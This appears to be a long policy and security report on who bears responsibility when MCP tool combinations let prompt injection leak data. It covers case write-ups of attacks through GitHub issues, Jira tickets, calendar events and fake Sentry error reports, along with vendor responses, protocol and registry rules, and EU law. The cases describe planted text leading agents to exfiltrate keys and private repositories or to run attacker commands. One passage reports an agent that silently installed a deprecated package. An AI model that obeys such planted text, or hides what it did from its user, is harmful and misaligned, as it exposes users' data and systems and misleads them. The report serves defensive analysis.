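The frequency of harm also depends on how often agents encounter planted text and follow it. Suppose 21% of sessions have the trifecta and 36% of attacks succeed, as in the ten chains, where approval was automatic. If one session in 10,000 contained planted text, there would be about 8 leaks per million sessions, and if one in 100 did, about 760. Platform operators could narrow that range by counting how often outside text in their hosts is followed by an attempt to send private data to an unfamiliar address.

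## What reported cases show about who fixes a dangerous combination

Until platform operators publish such counts, the best evidence on how vendors handle dangerous combinations comes from security researchers who built and reported them. The table compares six attacks that each start with prompt injection and end with the agent leaking data or running the attacker's code. Dates are the earliest known for each report.

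| Case | Tools involved | Who received the report | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, May 2025 | One server that reaches public and private projects | Not stated | No change reported |
| Web page and file converter, May 2025 | Fetch server and markdownify server | The converter's maintainer | The converter |
| Support ticket, June 2025 | Jira server and Cursor's own tools | Cursor | No change reported; advice to users |
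| Git and files, June 2025 | Git server and filesystem server | Anthropic | The Git server |
| Calendar event, February 2026 | Google Calendar and Desktop Commander servers | Anthropic | Anthropic declined to act |
| False error report, June 2026 | Sentry server and the coding agent's own command tool | Sentry | A filter for one string of text |

### Faults that one developer could fix

Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes an agent with two servers. Fetch, an official server from Anthropic, retrieves web pages, and markdownify converts files and pages to Markdown, a simple text format. Fetch brought in the attacker's text. The agent could also use Fetch to send stolen data out, by putting the data in the address of the next page it requested. The private data came through markdownify, which had an ordinary programming fault that let it open any file its process could read.

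Snyk told the converter's maintainer on 6 May 2025 and supplied the fixes itself, which the maintainer had merged by the next day. The fixes took longer to reach users. Snyk's *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package* (2025), an entry in its flaw database dated three weeks later, said the fix was in the source code but not in any published release. *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, still listed every version as vulnerable after an update in April 2026. By July 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025) listed 1.0.0 as the first safe version.

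Snyk reports no change to Fetch, which had worked as its developers intended. The patch reduced how much private data an agent could reach, but an agent with both servers presumably still has the whole trifecta.

The Git case took much longer. Git is the system most programmers use to track changes to code, and Anthropic maintains an official server for it. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three faults in that server. It never checked requests against a user's restriction to one repository (a project folder), it could turn any folder into a repository, and it let an attacker overwrite files. With the Git server alone, an attacker could delete files or load them into the model's context. Running code required a second tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server.

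Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025, and it was closed the next day as "informative". A second report on 6 July added the overwriting fault and the route to running code. Anthropic reopened the case later that month and accepted it on 10 September. Cyata dates the fix to 17 December, almost six months after the first report. Part of the fix may have come sooner, since INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) states that version 2025.9.25 removed the tool for creating repositories. The Hacker News (2026) gives 2025.12.18 as the version that restored the one-repository limit.

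Anthropic may have taken the report seriously because it showed what the two servers could do together. But the second report also contained a new fault in the Git server, so we can't tell from the timeline whether the combination or the new fault mattered.

The three reported faults were all fixed in the Git server. Cyata says some of the ways an agent could write files have also become more restricted since then, but doesn't say which or by whom. None of the accounts mentions a host that warns users about the combination. Cyata instead advised users to audit which servers they run together, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* repeated the advice.

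Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable* uses the case as its model of a combination risk that nobody systematically controls, and calls each server defensible in isolation. That is too generous to the Git server, which ignored a limit its user had set. This flaw also made a fix possible, because Anthropic could break the chain by correcting one server, without deciding whether Git and file access belong in the same session.

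Owners can each fix this kind of fault in their own servers without coordinating. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a researcher's account of five organisations that did so, including Google, the bank JPMorgan and the French government's digital agency. They all fixed server-side request forgery, a weakness that lets an outsider make a server fetch addresses it should not reach.

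### Vendors that left the combination to others

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack that starts with an email to customer support. Many companies automatically copy such emails from Zendesk, a customer-service system, into Jira, where developers track their work. A developer who asks Cursor to deal with a Jira ticket may therefore be giving it text written by a stranger. Cursor's own tools can read files and make web requests, so the attack needs only one MCP server. Strictly, it does not meet the definition of a combination risk, but the host's built-in tools provide the capabilities that would otherwise come from other servers.

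In Zenity's first test, Cursor leaked a login token from the project's code. In the second, it found dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer and asked for approval to send them. A setting that should have protected files outside the project did not stop Cursor from reading them.

Zenity reported the problem to Cursor on 27 June 2025, and Cursor replied three days later that it was a known issue. Cursor agreed that MCP servers present a serious risk, especially those that connect to untrusted data. It said it always recommends that users review each server before installing it and use only servers that access trusted content. It also recommended features such as `.cursorignore`, a file in which users list what the agent should not read. Zenity considers that file a best-effort measure.

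Willison (2025) objected that Cursor was asking users to cut off untrusted content, which is difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. For example, a developer who reviewed the Jira server would find a well-known product containing the company's own tickets. Whether outsiders can write those tickets depends on the link to Zendesk, which somebody else in the company set up, perhaps years earlier. Cursor's advice would have made more sense addressed to the company's IT department.

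Anthropic gave the fullest argument for declining to fix a dangerous combination. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, by the browser security company LayerX, describes an attack in which a user asks Claude to check recent calendar events and "take care of it". One event contains instructions to download and run a program, and Claude carries them out through Desktop Commander, a server for running commands on the user's computer. LayerX reported this to Anthropic, which decided not to fix it.

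According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic considered the flaw outside its "current threat model". It described MCP in Claude Desktop as a local development tool that works within the user's environment. Users choose and configure the servers, and the permissions they grant determine what the servers can reach. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has intentionally installed both tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommends the same caution with MCP servers as with other third-party software.

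LayerX says the attack needed no confirmation prompt. This is compatible with Anthropic's account if the tester had turned prompts off, but LayerX doesn't discuss whether that happened. LayerX also argues that calendar data should never pass automatically to a tool that runs code unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. Anthropic's answer amounts to saying the user did consent. So the dispute is about whether permission to use two tools includes permission for text from one to direct the other.

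Anthropic has a point about Desktop Commander. Someone who lets an agent run any command without asking accepts a large risk, and the attacker's text could have come from a web page instead of a calendar. But the comparison with third-party software is weak. Installing a calendar and a command line on an ordinary computer doesn't let the author of an invitation run commands. That becomes possible when a model reads the invitation and chooses the next tool. Here Anthropic supplied both the model and the host, and it distributes the extensions through its own marketplace.

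Roy Paz, who led the LayerX research, called for a "shared responsibility" model that would state who secures each layer of an AI product. He gave the flaw the maximum rating of 10.0, which was not an independent assessment. The demonstration seems to have had some effect elsewhere, since the maintainers of MCP cited a calendar attack of this kind when they discussed tool labels.

Sentry said much less when it declined. Its error-monitoring service accepts reports from anyone who has a public key, which websites publish in their code by design. In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), an attacker sends a false error report containing a command disguised as repair advice. A coding agent reads the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command with its own tool.

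The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it but rejected a root fix as "technically not defensible". Instead, it added a filter that blocks one particular string, which an attacker can presumably avoid by using different words. Sentry's position is still easier to justify than Cursor's or Anthropic's, because Sentry has to accept error reports from strangers' browsers, can't reliably recognise every wording of an instruction, and doesn't control the tool that runs the command.

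The agents' makers do control that tool. Tenet hijacked Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex with an 85% success rate in controlled tests, even when it had told the agents to ignore untrusted data. The Next Web reports no response from any of the three makers.

### One server with the whole trifecta

If vendors declined these reports only because the tools had different owners, a single server with all three ingredients should have been easier to fix. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out that the official GitHub server is such a case. Anyone can post an issue (a public bug report or comment) on a public project. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), an agent read a malicious issue, opened the user's private projects and posted what it found there to the public one. The demonstration leaked the test user's salary and plans to move abroad.

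Yet Invariant Labs did not blame the server's code, and concluded that GitHub could not resolve the problem alone by patching the server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent can access the private projects because the server works on the user's own account. Invariant Labs recommended that those who run the agents use permission controls to limit each agent to the projects it needs. An example is a rule that the agent may use only one project per session, which Invariant Labs' own product could enforce. It also recommended continuously monitoring the agent's dealings with its servers, and suggested its scanner, mcp-scan, for this.

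GitHub could probably have enforced much of the one-project rule itself, because its server receives all the calls that need to be compared. It would have needed a way to tell sessions apart and a way for users to turn the rule off for work that spans several projects. The rule also wouldn't stop the agent from sending private code out through another server. GitHub could still do more here than Sentry could about somebody else's command tool.

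A search found no public reply from GitHub to the report. The remaining safeguard was that users had to approve each call. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful developers could avoid the leak by checking what the agent was about to do, but the researchers suspected that many had chosen "always allow".

### What vendors accept as a defect

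In the two cases that led to patches, a server did something its developer had not intended. In the other four, every tool worked as its maker intended, and no reported fix went beyond a narrow filter. Six cases are a small and selective sample, since researchers choose what to publish. But the GitHub case suggests that even a single owner won't fix the problem unless it agrees that the server is behaving wrongly.

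Reports about single servers support this. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* includes three replies that its researchers received. The maintainers of a server for managing Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, replied after 80 days that they had patched the fault. The developers of Archon OS dismissed a report because their product was only a local application for now. Microsoft said its MarkItDown server was "working as designed". Stanley describes a weakness that lets MarkItDown fetch addresses inside a company's network. The maintainer of markdownify corrected the same kind of fault within a day.

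Anthropic has also made its argument about user permission in cases that don't involve combined tools. In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX Security reports that MCP's official software kits will run any operating-system command placed in a server's launch settings. Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability, because the user must explicitly permit the change to the settings file. It later revised its security policy to advise caution with this kind of connection and to make developers responsible for securing their code. OX Security answered that developers are not security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix a weakness in a kit they trust.

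The usual system for reporting flaws also works badly for combinations. A record in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, names a product and its affected versions. That works for the converter, whose users can update to 1.0.0, but a set of servers that all work properly has no faulty version to replace. Even the Git case appears in CVE as three faults in the Git server, so a company that relies on CVE would learn to update that server but might never review its use alongside the filesystem server.

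A fault can also lie entirely in one server and still have nobody to fix it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes four serious flaws that Glow Labs found in old reference servers that agents still install. The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope because they had archived the servers in May 2025, though they said they would consider a deprecation warning on the npm package. Since July 2025, developers and their agents have made more than 17.3 million downloads of the packages that Glow Labs counted.

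Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow named four parties that could help:

- Package owners could correct the flaws, which he considers the only fix that protects people who keep using the old servers.
- Host makers could refuse the packages or warn about them, including those already on a user's machine.
- Model providers could update what their models know about package names, though he thinks the cost makes this unlikely.
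- Security companies could block the packages through checkpoints that many hosts already offer.

Cohen objects that the second remedy works only if every host adopts it. Protecting all users would require that, but a host maker could still protect its own users without waiting for the others.

The research also weakens the argument that users have chosen their servers. Glow Labs examined sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested one of the old packages. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently supplied the name from its training data, and the user had asked for it in only 2%. The sample doesn't show how common such sessions are, but a developer who types "set up a GitHub MCP" has not knowingly chosen an abandoned package. In one session, the agent looked the package up, learned that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

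### Demonstrations and victims

All six cases in the table are researchers' demonstrations. A search found no confirmed attack on a real victim that depended on combining tools from two or more servers. GCVE lists only a proof of concept for the converter's file-reading flaw. Aviatrix, a security vendor, reports no confirmed exploitation of the Git flaws, and Help Net Security reports none for the archived servers.

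Tenet's research comes closest to a real attack. Tenet identified 2,388 organisations whose set-up exposed them, and says more than 100 agents acted on its planted errors in controlled testing. It also reports confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. The method therefore seems to have worked outside a laboratory, but researchers planted the errors, and Tenet doesn't report any theft.

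Large numbers in headlines can obscure this distinction. LayerX estimated that the flaw could affect more than 10,000 active users. OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026) repeats the number. It is an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Counting such entries as attacks would overstate the harm.

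Nobody has publicly shown a loss from these attacks, so a vendor that declines to act on a dangerous combination has faced little pressure from compensation claims. There may still be unreported victims. The agent uses access that its user gave it, so security software may not detect anything unusual, and a company that finds its keys stolen may never trace the theft to a support ticket. Another possible reason for the lack of reported losses is that attackers had easier methods.

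## What protocol documents, registries and platform operators accept and decline

There have been no compensation claims to establish who is responsible for a dangerous combination of tools, so the parties have mostly divided the work among themselves, through specifications, moderation policies and terms for developers.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, gives most of the responsibility for checking these risks to the host, which controls interactions between servers and enforces security boundaries and consent. The host handles the complicated coordination because the protocol's designers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build". They also wanted users to be able to combine servers "seamlessly".

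### Which demands bind the host

The specification's architecture page describes the host's role but does not require any host to fill it. The specification follows a convention from internet standards, in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the November 2025 version, gives the words this force only when they are in capitals. The architecture page contains neither word in capitals.

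The November overview also states that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and that users must understand all data access and operations. Because "must" is in lower case, neither requirement is binding on a strict reading, and no host could guarantee that its users understand. The next sentence uses a capitalised keyword, but it only recommends that developers build good consent procedures. A host that runs every call without asking could therefore still claim to conform.

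The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's page on tools contains binding security requirements, most of which apply to servers. In this table, the client is the part of the host that talks to one server.

| Party | Binding | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | Announce changes to its tools |
| Client | Distrust tool annotations unless they come from a trusted server; reject tools with malformed header settings | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before a call, check results before the model reads them, keep logs |

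The specification has binding security requirements for servers, but almost none for a host that combines them. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, Mohiuddin overstates this by writing that the specification has none at all.

Some binding demands are very specific, such as the header rule. A developer can mark an input so that the client copies it into the header of a web request, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. If the mark breaks the format rules, for example because the header name contains a space, a client that uses MCP's standard web connection must drop the tool from its list. Hosts have no similar duty to refuse a tool over the lethal trifecta.

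Two of the recommendations could have helped prevent the leak of the keys. Showing the inputs before the call would have let the user see the attacker's address and the contents of the key file, and the maintainers recommend it to avoid data theft. Checking results before the model reads them might have caught the planted post, though the maintainers don't specify what to look for. But both measures work one call at a time, so the user would see a strange email without learning that a search result had prompted it.

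The maintainers are stricter about what happens when a user adds a server. Under Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a client that offers one-click set-up of local servers must show the exact command it will run, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit approval. These requirements cover only the new server, but the host can also identify the servers the user already has at that point. It could count the capability labels and add a warning such as "together with your web reader and mailbox, this server could let a stranger obtain your files".

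### What changed in July 2026

The Agentic AI Foundation wrote in its account of the July release that MCP faces unique attacks and enforcement problems because one client typically connects to many servers. The remedy it describes applies to logins. When a response includes the login service's name, the client must now check that it matches the expected service before using the login code. This stops an attacker from passing off one login service as another, but the leak of the keys did not require a fake login.

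Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes, and none of them gives the host a duty to assess tools together. Some of the changes and deprecations still affect combination risk:

- A server's tool list must no longer vary between connections, although it may vary with the user's permissions or change over time. A scanner and a user with the same permissions should therefore get the same list on the same day.
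- Each tool list now comes with a period for which the client may treat it as fresh. The host can use this to decide when to fetch the list again and recount the labels.
- The maintainers deprecated `allServers`, a setting with which a server could ask the host to include material from every connected server in a request to the model. It remains in the specification for now.
- They also deprecated Roots, a feature through which a server could ask which folders it should work in. They suggest passing folders as tool inputs or fixing them in the server's configuration.

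If a deployer replaces Roots with a folder fixed in the configuration, planted text can't change that folder through a tool call. If the folder is instead a tool input, the model fills it in, so an attacker can try to influence the model's choice.

Another change gives agents something new to leak. MCP no longer has sessions of its own, so a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, returns a code called a handle, which the model passes back in later calls. The handle sits in the same context as everything the other servers return. Servers that check logins must not accept a handle as proof of identity. But on a server without logins, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the maintainers advise making handles hard to guess and limiting how long they last. This helps against guessing, but planted text could still cause the model to pass a handle to another server.

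Akamai, a security company, says the release eliminates several older weaknesses, including unsolicited prompts from servers, but lists application-managed state among the new openings for abuse. That concern follows fairly directly from how handles work, although Akamai has a commercial interest in raising it.

The maintainers built an advance check into one new feature, which lets servers supply interactive pages for the host to display. Tools declare these pages early so that hosts can review them before anything runs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A host could review the combined tool list in the same way, since it has the list before the first call.

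The Model Context Protocol's release plan sets target dates of 30 March and 28 September 2027 for the next two versions, with planning to start eight months before each. On that schedule, planning for the March version began in late July 2026, so a binding duty for hosts proposed now may have to wait for the September version.

### Tests for software kits, but not for hosts

A binding duty would also require someone to verify compliance. In their November 2025 overview, MCP's maintainers concede that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. For example, a tool call has no required field that records whether a person approved it, so a server could receive the same message whether or not the host asked for approval.

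The MCP project does test the software kits from which developers build clients and servers. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System* describes three tiers:

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Time to resolve a critical bug | 7 days | 2 weeks | No requirement |

The project verifies kits against published criteria, which count security flaws with a severity of at least 7.0 out of 10 as critical bugs. It can demote a Tier 1 kit if a test keeps failing for four weeks.

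However, the tests run standard scenarios and check the messages between client and server. They don't rate finished hosts, and the messages wouldn't show how a host dealt with its user. A code editor built on a Tier 1 kit could exchange flawless messages while the keys leaked.

A researcher who demonstrated that leak could report it to the project, but the maintainers might not count it as a vulnerability. The reporting rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) cover flaws in the specification or the official kits, such as login bypasses, injection bugs and leaked tokens. The maintainers also list intended behaviours that they don't treat as vulnerabilities. A common example is an attack between a client and a local server that it started, since both may run with the same privileges. The key leak doesn't require a bug in a kit, so the researcher would have to argue that the protocol is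 at fault, as Zhao, Hou and colleagues did when they traced the leak to gaps in MCP's design.

A deployer can get stricter rules by adding a gateway. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for such software, requires every component to deny a call on any error. The gateway also compares tool definitions with an earlier baseline, which can reveal a rug pull or a legitimate update that adds an outlet. These controls don't depend on the host maker, but someone has to install and configure them, which few home users will do.

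### The registry passes the checking up and down

The official registry is the central public record of MCP servers, and its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft. According to Model Context Protocol's introduction to the registry, it stores records that point to servers, not the code itself. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. This check makes it hard for a stranger to publish under a company's name, but it doesn't test what the server can do.

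The registry is still in preview, and its maintainers tell users in Model Context Protocol's moderation policy to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but leave up servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. A flawed converter like the one Snyk reported could therefore stay listed.

The registry's maintainers rely on two other groups for security checks. Package registries such as npm, PyPI and Docker Hub hold the code and run their own scans. Marketplaces and other catalogues, such as the GitHub MCP Registry, copy the registry's records and can add checks or ratings.

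Package registries and downstream catalogues may both leave servers unchecked. The operator of a remote server may never have published its code in a public package registry, so npm or PyPI may have nothing to scan. Downstream catalogues may add checks, but the official registry doesn't require them to. The maintainers intend hosts to get their records from these catalogues, not directly from the official registry. The last catalogue before the host is therefore better placed than the official registry to warn about combinations, although it still doesn't know what else the user has connected.

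Even removal depends on these catalogues. When the maintainers take a server down, they usually mark its record as deleted but keep it accessible. They expect catalogues to fetch new records regularly, perhaps once an hour. A catalogue that fetches less often, or ignores the mark, will keep offering the server.

The registry's terms of service, in effect since 2 September 2025, leave the remaining work to users (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The operators provide the registry "as is", disclaim responsibility for every server in it, and recommend that users evaluate each server and whether it suits their purpose. A user could follow this advice for every server and still lose the keys. Many users will never see the advice because they will find servers through a catalogue or their host.

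Labelling every listed server would take thousands of hours, so it would be unfair to expect much more from a community project with few moderators. But the terms make it easier for others to do that work. Developers place their servers' records in the public domain and agree that others may process the information in them, for example by running automated security scans of the code. A company could copy the records and publish its own labels without asking each developer for permission.

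Such a catalogue would still miss the servers that companies run only for their own staff. The official registry doesn't accept private servers, and its maintainers advise companies to list them in their own private registries. The most sensitive data a company's agent handles may well come from one of these servers, and only the company can label it.

### Anthropic's three labels

Anthropic calls a server that a user connects to Claude a connector. In its directory guide, Anthropic distinguishes three kinds by how much it has reviewed them:

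| Label | Anthropic's review |
|---|---|
| Verified | A test of the connector's tools for quality and compatibility, and a finding that it met the directory's policy at the time |
| Community | A screening before listing, but no in-depth review |
| Custom | None, because the user added the connector |

Anthropic automatically scans every submitted connector for compliance with its policy, then lists it as Community by default. Developers can't apply for Verified review, but an automated assessment may later select a connector that seems highly useful to Claude's users. Reviewers then run a functional test of each tool.

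Selecting connectors by usefulness makes some sense, because a fault in a popular one can affect more people. But it doesn't identify the connectors that are most dangerous when combined with others. A mail connector with few users can send leaked data out as easily as a popular one.

Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit". A functional test establishes whether a tool works, and all three servers in the key leak worked. The developer also still runs the connector and can change its tools after the review. Users can therefore expect a Verified connector's tools to work, but the checkmark beside its name is weak evidence that it is safe to connect alongside a file reader and a mailbox.

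The label affects how the directory displays a connector and whether some features, such as embedded websites, are available, but once connected, a Community connector's tools have the same access as any other tools the user allows. Before the user connects one, Claude shows a reminder that nobody at Anthropic has reviewed it in depth. Anthropic also advises users to trust the developer, check the permissions requested at login, be alert to prompt injection and watch for changes in how tools behave. None of this advice covers which connectors to use together.

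### Directory rules about other software

In its directory policy, Anthropic (2026) says it reviews submissions for compatibility with other software as well as for safety and security. That could suggest a joint review. The policy's rules about other software, however, are conditions that each connector has to meet by itself:

- Its tool descriptions must not create confusion or conflict with other software in the directory.
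- It must not intentionally make Claude call other tools unless the user wants this.
- It must not interfere with Claude's calls to other tools unless the user wants this.

Anthropic also forbids hidden instructions. Together these rules would exclude the time-telling server that attacked a separate wallet server in the AgentBound tests, but none of the three servers in the leak of the keys, because the instruction in that case came from a stranger's post.

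One rule does hold for every combination of listed connectors. Anthropic doesn't list software that transfers money or cryptocurrency unless it has given written permission. Barring such an exception, a user who connects only listed software should never have a payment tool in a session. Anthropic can exclude payments everywhere because it is willing to do without them, but it could hardly ban email in the same way. Users can still add a payment server themselves as a Custom connector, which Anthropic doesn't review.

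Plugins come closest to giving a reviewer a set of tools to assess together. Developers must normally own or control any online service their software connects to, but a plugin may connect to any connector that Anthropic has approved for the directory, so one submission can include several connectors. The policy has no rule about what those connectors may be able to do together, although a reviewer could assess the combination without knowing anything about a particular user. Anthropic also requires the tool annotations that MCP leaves optional, in particular those that mark whether a tool is read-only and whether it can be destructive, but neither identifies private data.

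None of the review steps Anthropic describes examines a set of connectors together. OpenAI, Microsoft, GitHub and Docker write their own rules, so they may review what they list differently.

### Who pays under Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's terms for developers define who bears the potential costs more fully than who must check for risks. A developer who submits a connector guarantees that its ordinary use complies with the law and the directory policy. The developer must also provide a way to report vulnerabilities and investigate reports with reasonable care. Anthropic may test or remove a connector at any time. It states in the directory policy that it conducts ongoing reviews, but under the developer terms it accepts no obligation to monitor connectors.

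The developer also agrees to indemnify Anthropic, or cover what Anthropic has to pay, for claims related to the connector or to users' interactions with it. If all three servers in the leak of the keys were listed connectors and the user won compensation from Anthropic, this wording would allow Anthropic to ask each developer to cover the claim, although none of them could see the other two connectors. The terms don't specify how the developers would split the cost. It is unclear whether a court would enforce so broad a promise against a developer whose tool worked properly.

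This arrangement conflicts with the argument that responsibility should follow practical control, because Anthropic makes the host that holds the combined tool list. It could also weaken Anthropic's financial reason to check combinations. That effect is probably limited, since many developers could not afford to cover a large claim and Anthropic would then bear the loss. The promise doesn't reduce what a user could claim from Anthropic, because it is an agreement between Anthropic and the developer.

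The documents and the replies to researchers divide the work as follows. Nobody in the table has promised to assess a whole session.

| Party | Accepts | Passes on | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP's maintainers | Flaws in the specification and official kits | Control of interactions between servers, to the host | Enforcement of consent; reports about intended behaviour |
| Official registry | Proof of who publishes a server; removal of malware and spam | Security scans, to package registries and catalogues; evaluation, to users | Responsibility for any listed server |
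| Anthropic as directory operator | A scan of each submission; a functional test of some connectors | Compliance and the cost of claims, to developers; choice of connectors, to users | A security audit; an obligation to monitor |
| Anthropic and Cursor as host makers, in the reported cases | Advice and optional controls | Choice of servers and permissions, to users | A fix for the reported combination |
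| Developers in Anthropic's directory | Accurate descriptions, maintenance, investigation of reports, indemnity | Nothing under the terms | Nothing under the terms |

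## What law and official guidance require, and of whom

Even if a vendor's terms say it won't assess a session, the vendor must still meet any legal duty to do so. Three EU laws might impose such a duty. The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and the new Product Liability Directive determines who compensates the victims of a defective product. The EU had adopted all three by the end of October 2024, a few weeks before Anthropic released MCP, so applying them to combinations of tools takes some interpretation.

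Suppose a small firm in Dublin runs the agent that leaked the keys. The agent's host comes from an American company. Another company sells the search server, volunteers publish the file reader under an open-source licence, and the firm's email provider runs the mail server on its own computers. Being abroad doesn't exempt the American company from the AI Act, which covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

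### When the AI Act applies to an agent

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, the European Commission considers them covered by the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models. The company that puts a system on the market under its own name is the provider, and an organisation that uses the system is the deployer. In the example, the host's maker is the provider and the Dublin firm is the deployer. Nannini and colleagues note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the provider of an agent and the provider of its model may be different companies with different obligations.

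Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A system for finding conference posts and sending email fits neither description. If the host's maker has properly excluded high-risk uses, the Act requires nobody to assess the three servers, however dangerous they are together.

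The condition matters because general-purpose hosts have no single intended use. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other material suggests that such uses are feasible.

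Whatever its agent does, the Dublin firm must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out this duty for providers and deployers in the amended Article 4. A firm could include the lethal trifecta in its training, but the article doesn't require any particular level of knowledge, and a trained employee still needs to know which tools are connected.

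### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing what a system is for. Under European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, this happens in three cases:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

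The last case can arise when somebody connects a tool. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of a document summariser that somebody connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. The table applies the rules to that summariser and to a general-purpose host.

| System and use | Provider of the high-risk system | What the original maker must do |
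|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose host whose maker hasn't convincingly excluded high-risk uses | The maker, under the draft guidelines | Everything the Act requires of a provider |
| A summariser that the firm turns into a tool for ranking applicants | The firm | Give the firm documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing |
| The same summariser, whose maker had clearly specified that nobody should turn it into a high-risk system | The firm | Nothing under the duty to cooperate |

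In the last row, the firm becomes responsible for a system it may be unable to examine. The maker might know from its own tests how often the model follows planted text, but it would no longer have to tell the firm, even though this is when the firm most needs to know. The reason for this exception is that a company that sells a summariser shouldn't have to support every use a customer invents.

Adding a mail server to an agent that already ranks applicants wouldn't change the agent's purpose, but it could be a substantial modification. Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and the change either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the host's maker foresaw that customers would add servers, it remains the provider and has to account for those servers in its assessment. If it assessed only a fixed list of servers,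 a firm that adds another may become the provider. For high-risk agents, one of the two companies should therefore be responsible for the enlarged set of tools, but they could disagree about which.

The provider of a high-risk agent also has to meet Article 15, which requires resilience against faults that arise from interaction with people or other systems, including MCP servers. A provider that tested its agent without any of the servers customers normally connect would struggle to show that it met this requirement. However, the requirement doesn't explicitly cover combinations of tools, and most agents that can leak a file of keys aren't classed as high-risk.

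These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues report that those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

### Agreements with the makers of tools

Article 25 also covers the companies that supply the servers. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a tool, service or component used in it must make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the Dublin firm had become the provider of a high-risk agent, it would need one agreement with the company that sells the search server and another with its email provider.

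The provider wouldn't need an agreement with the volunteers. The requirement doesn't apply to people who make tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. This spares volunteers from negotiating with every company that downloads their code. But many MCP servers are open source, including the official file reader in Zhao and colleagues' most successful chain, so the exemption could cover much of what an agent uses. The provider must still make the whole system comply and has to find out for itself what those servers can do.

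Each agreement concerns one supplier. Article 25 does not require the search company to learn about the mail server, and the provider has to combine the information. That division makes sense, because only the provider knows all the suppliers. It would work better if every agreement covered the same facts, such as a tool's capability labels and how the supplier will announce changes. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, which could cover both.

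### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies whatever the agent's purpose. It covers "products with digital elements", which include ordinary software, and puts most of the duties on their manufacturers. In the example, the host and the commercial search server are such products if customers install them. The manufacturer's duties don't apply to the volunteers' file reader unless someone supplies it commercially. They probably don't apply to the remote mail server either, because the Act covers remote processing only if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer is responsible for the design of that processing.

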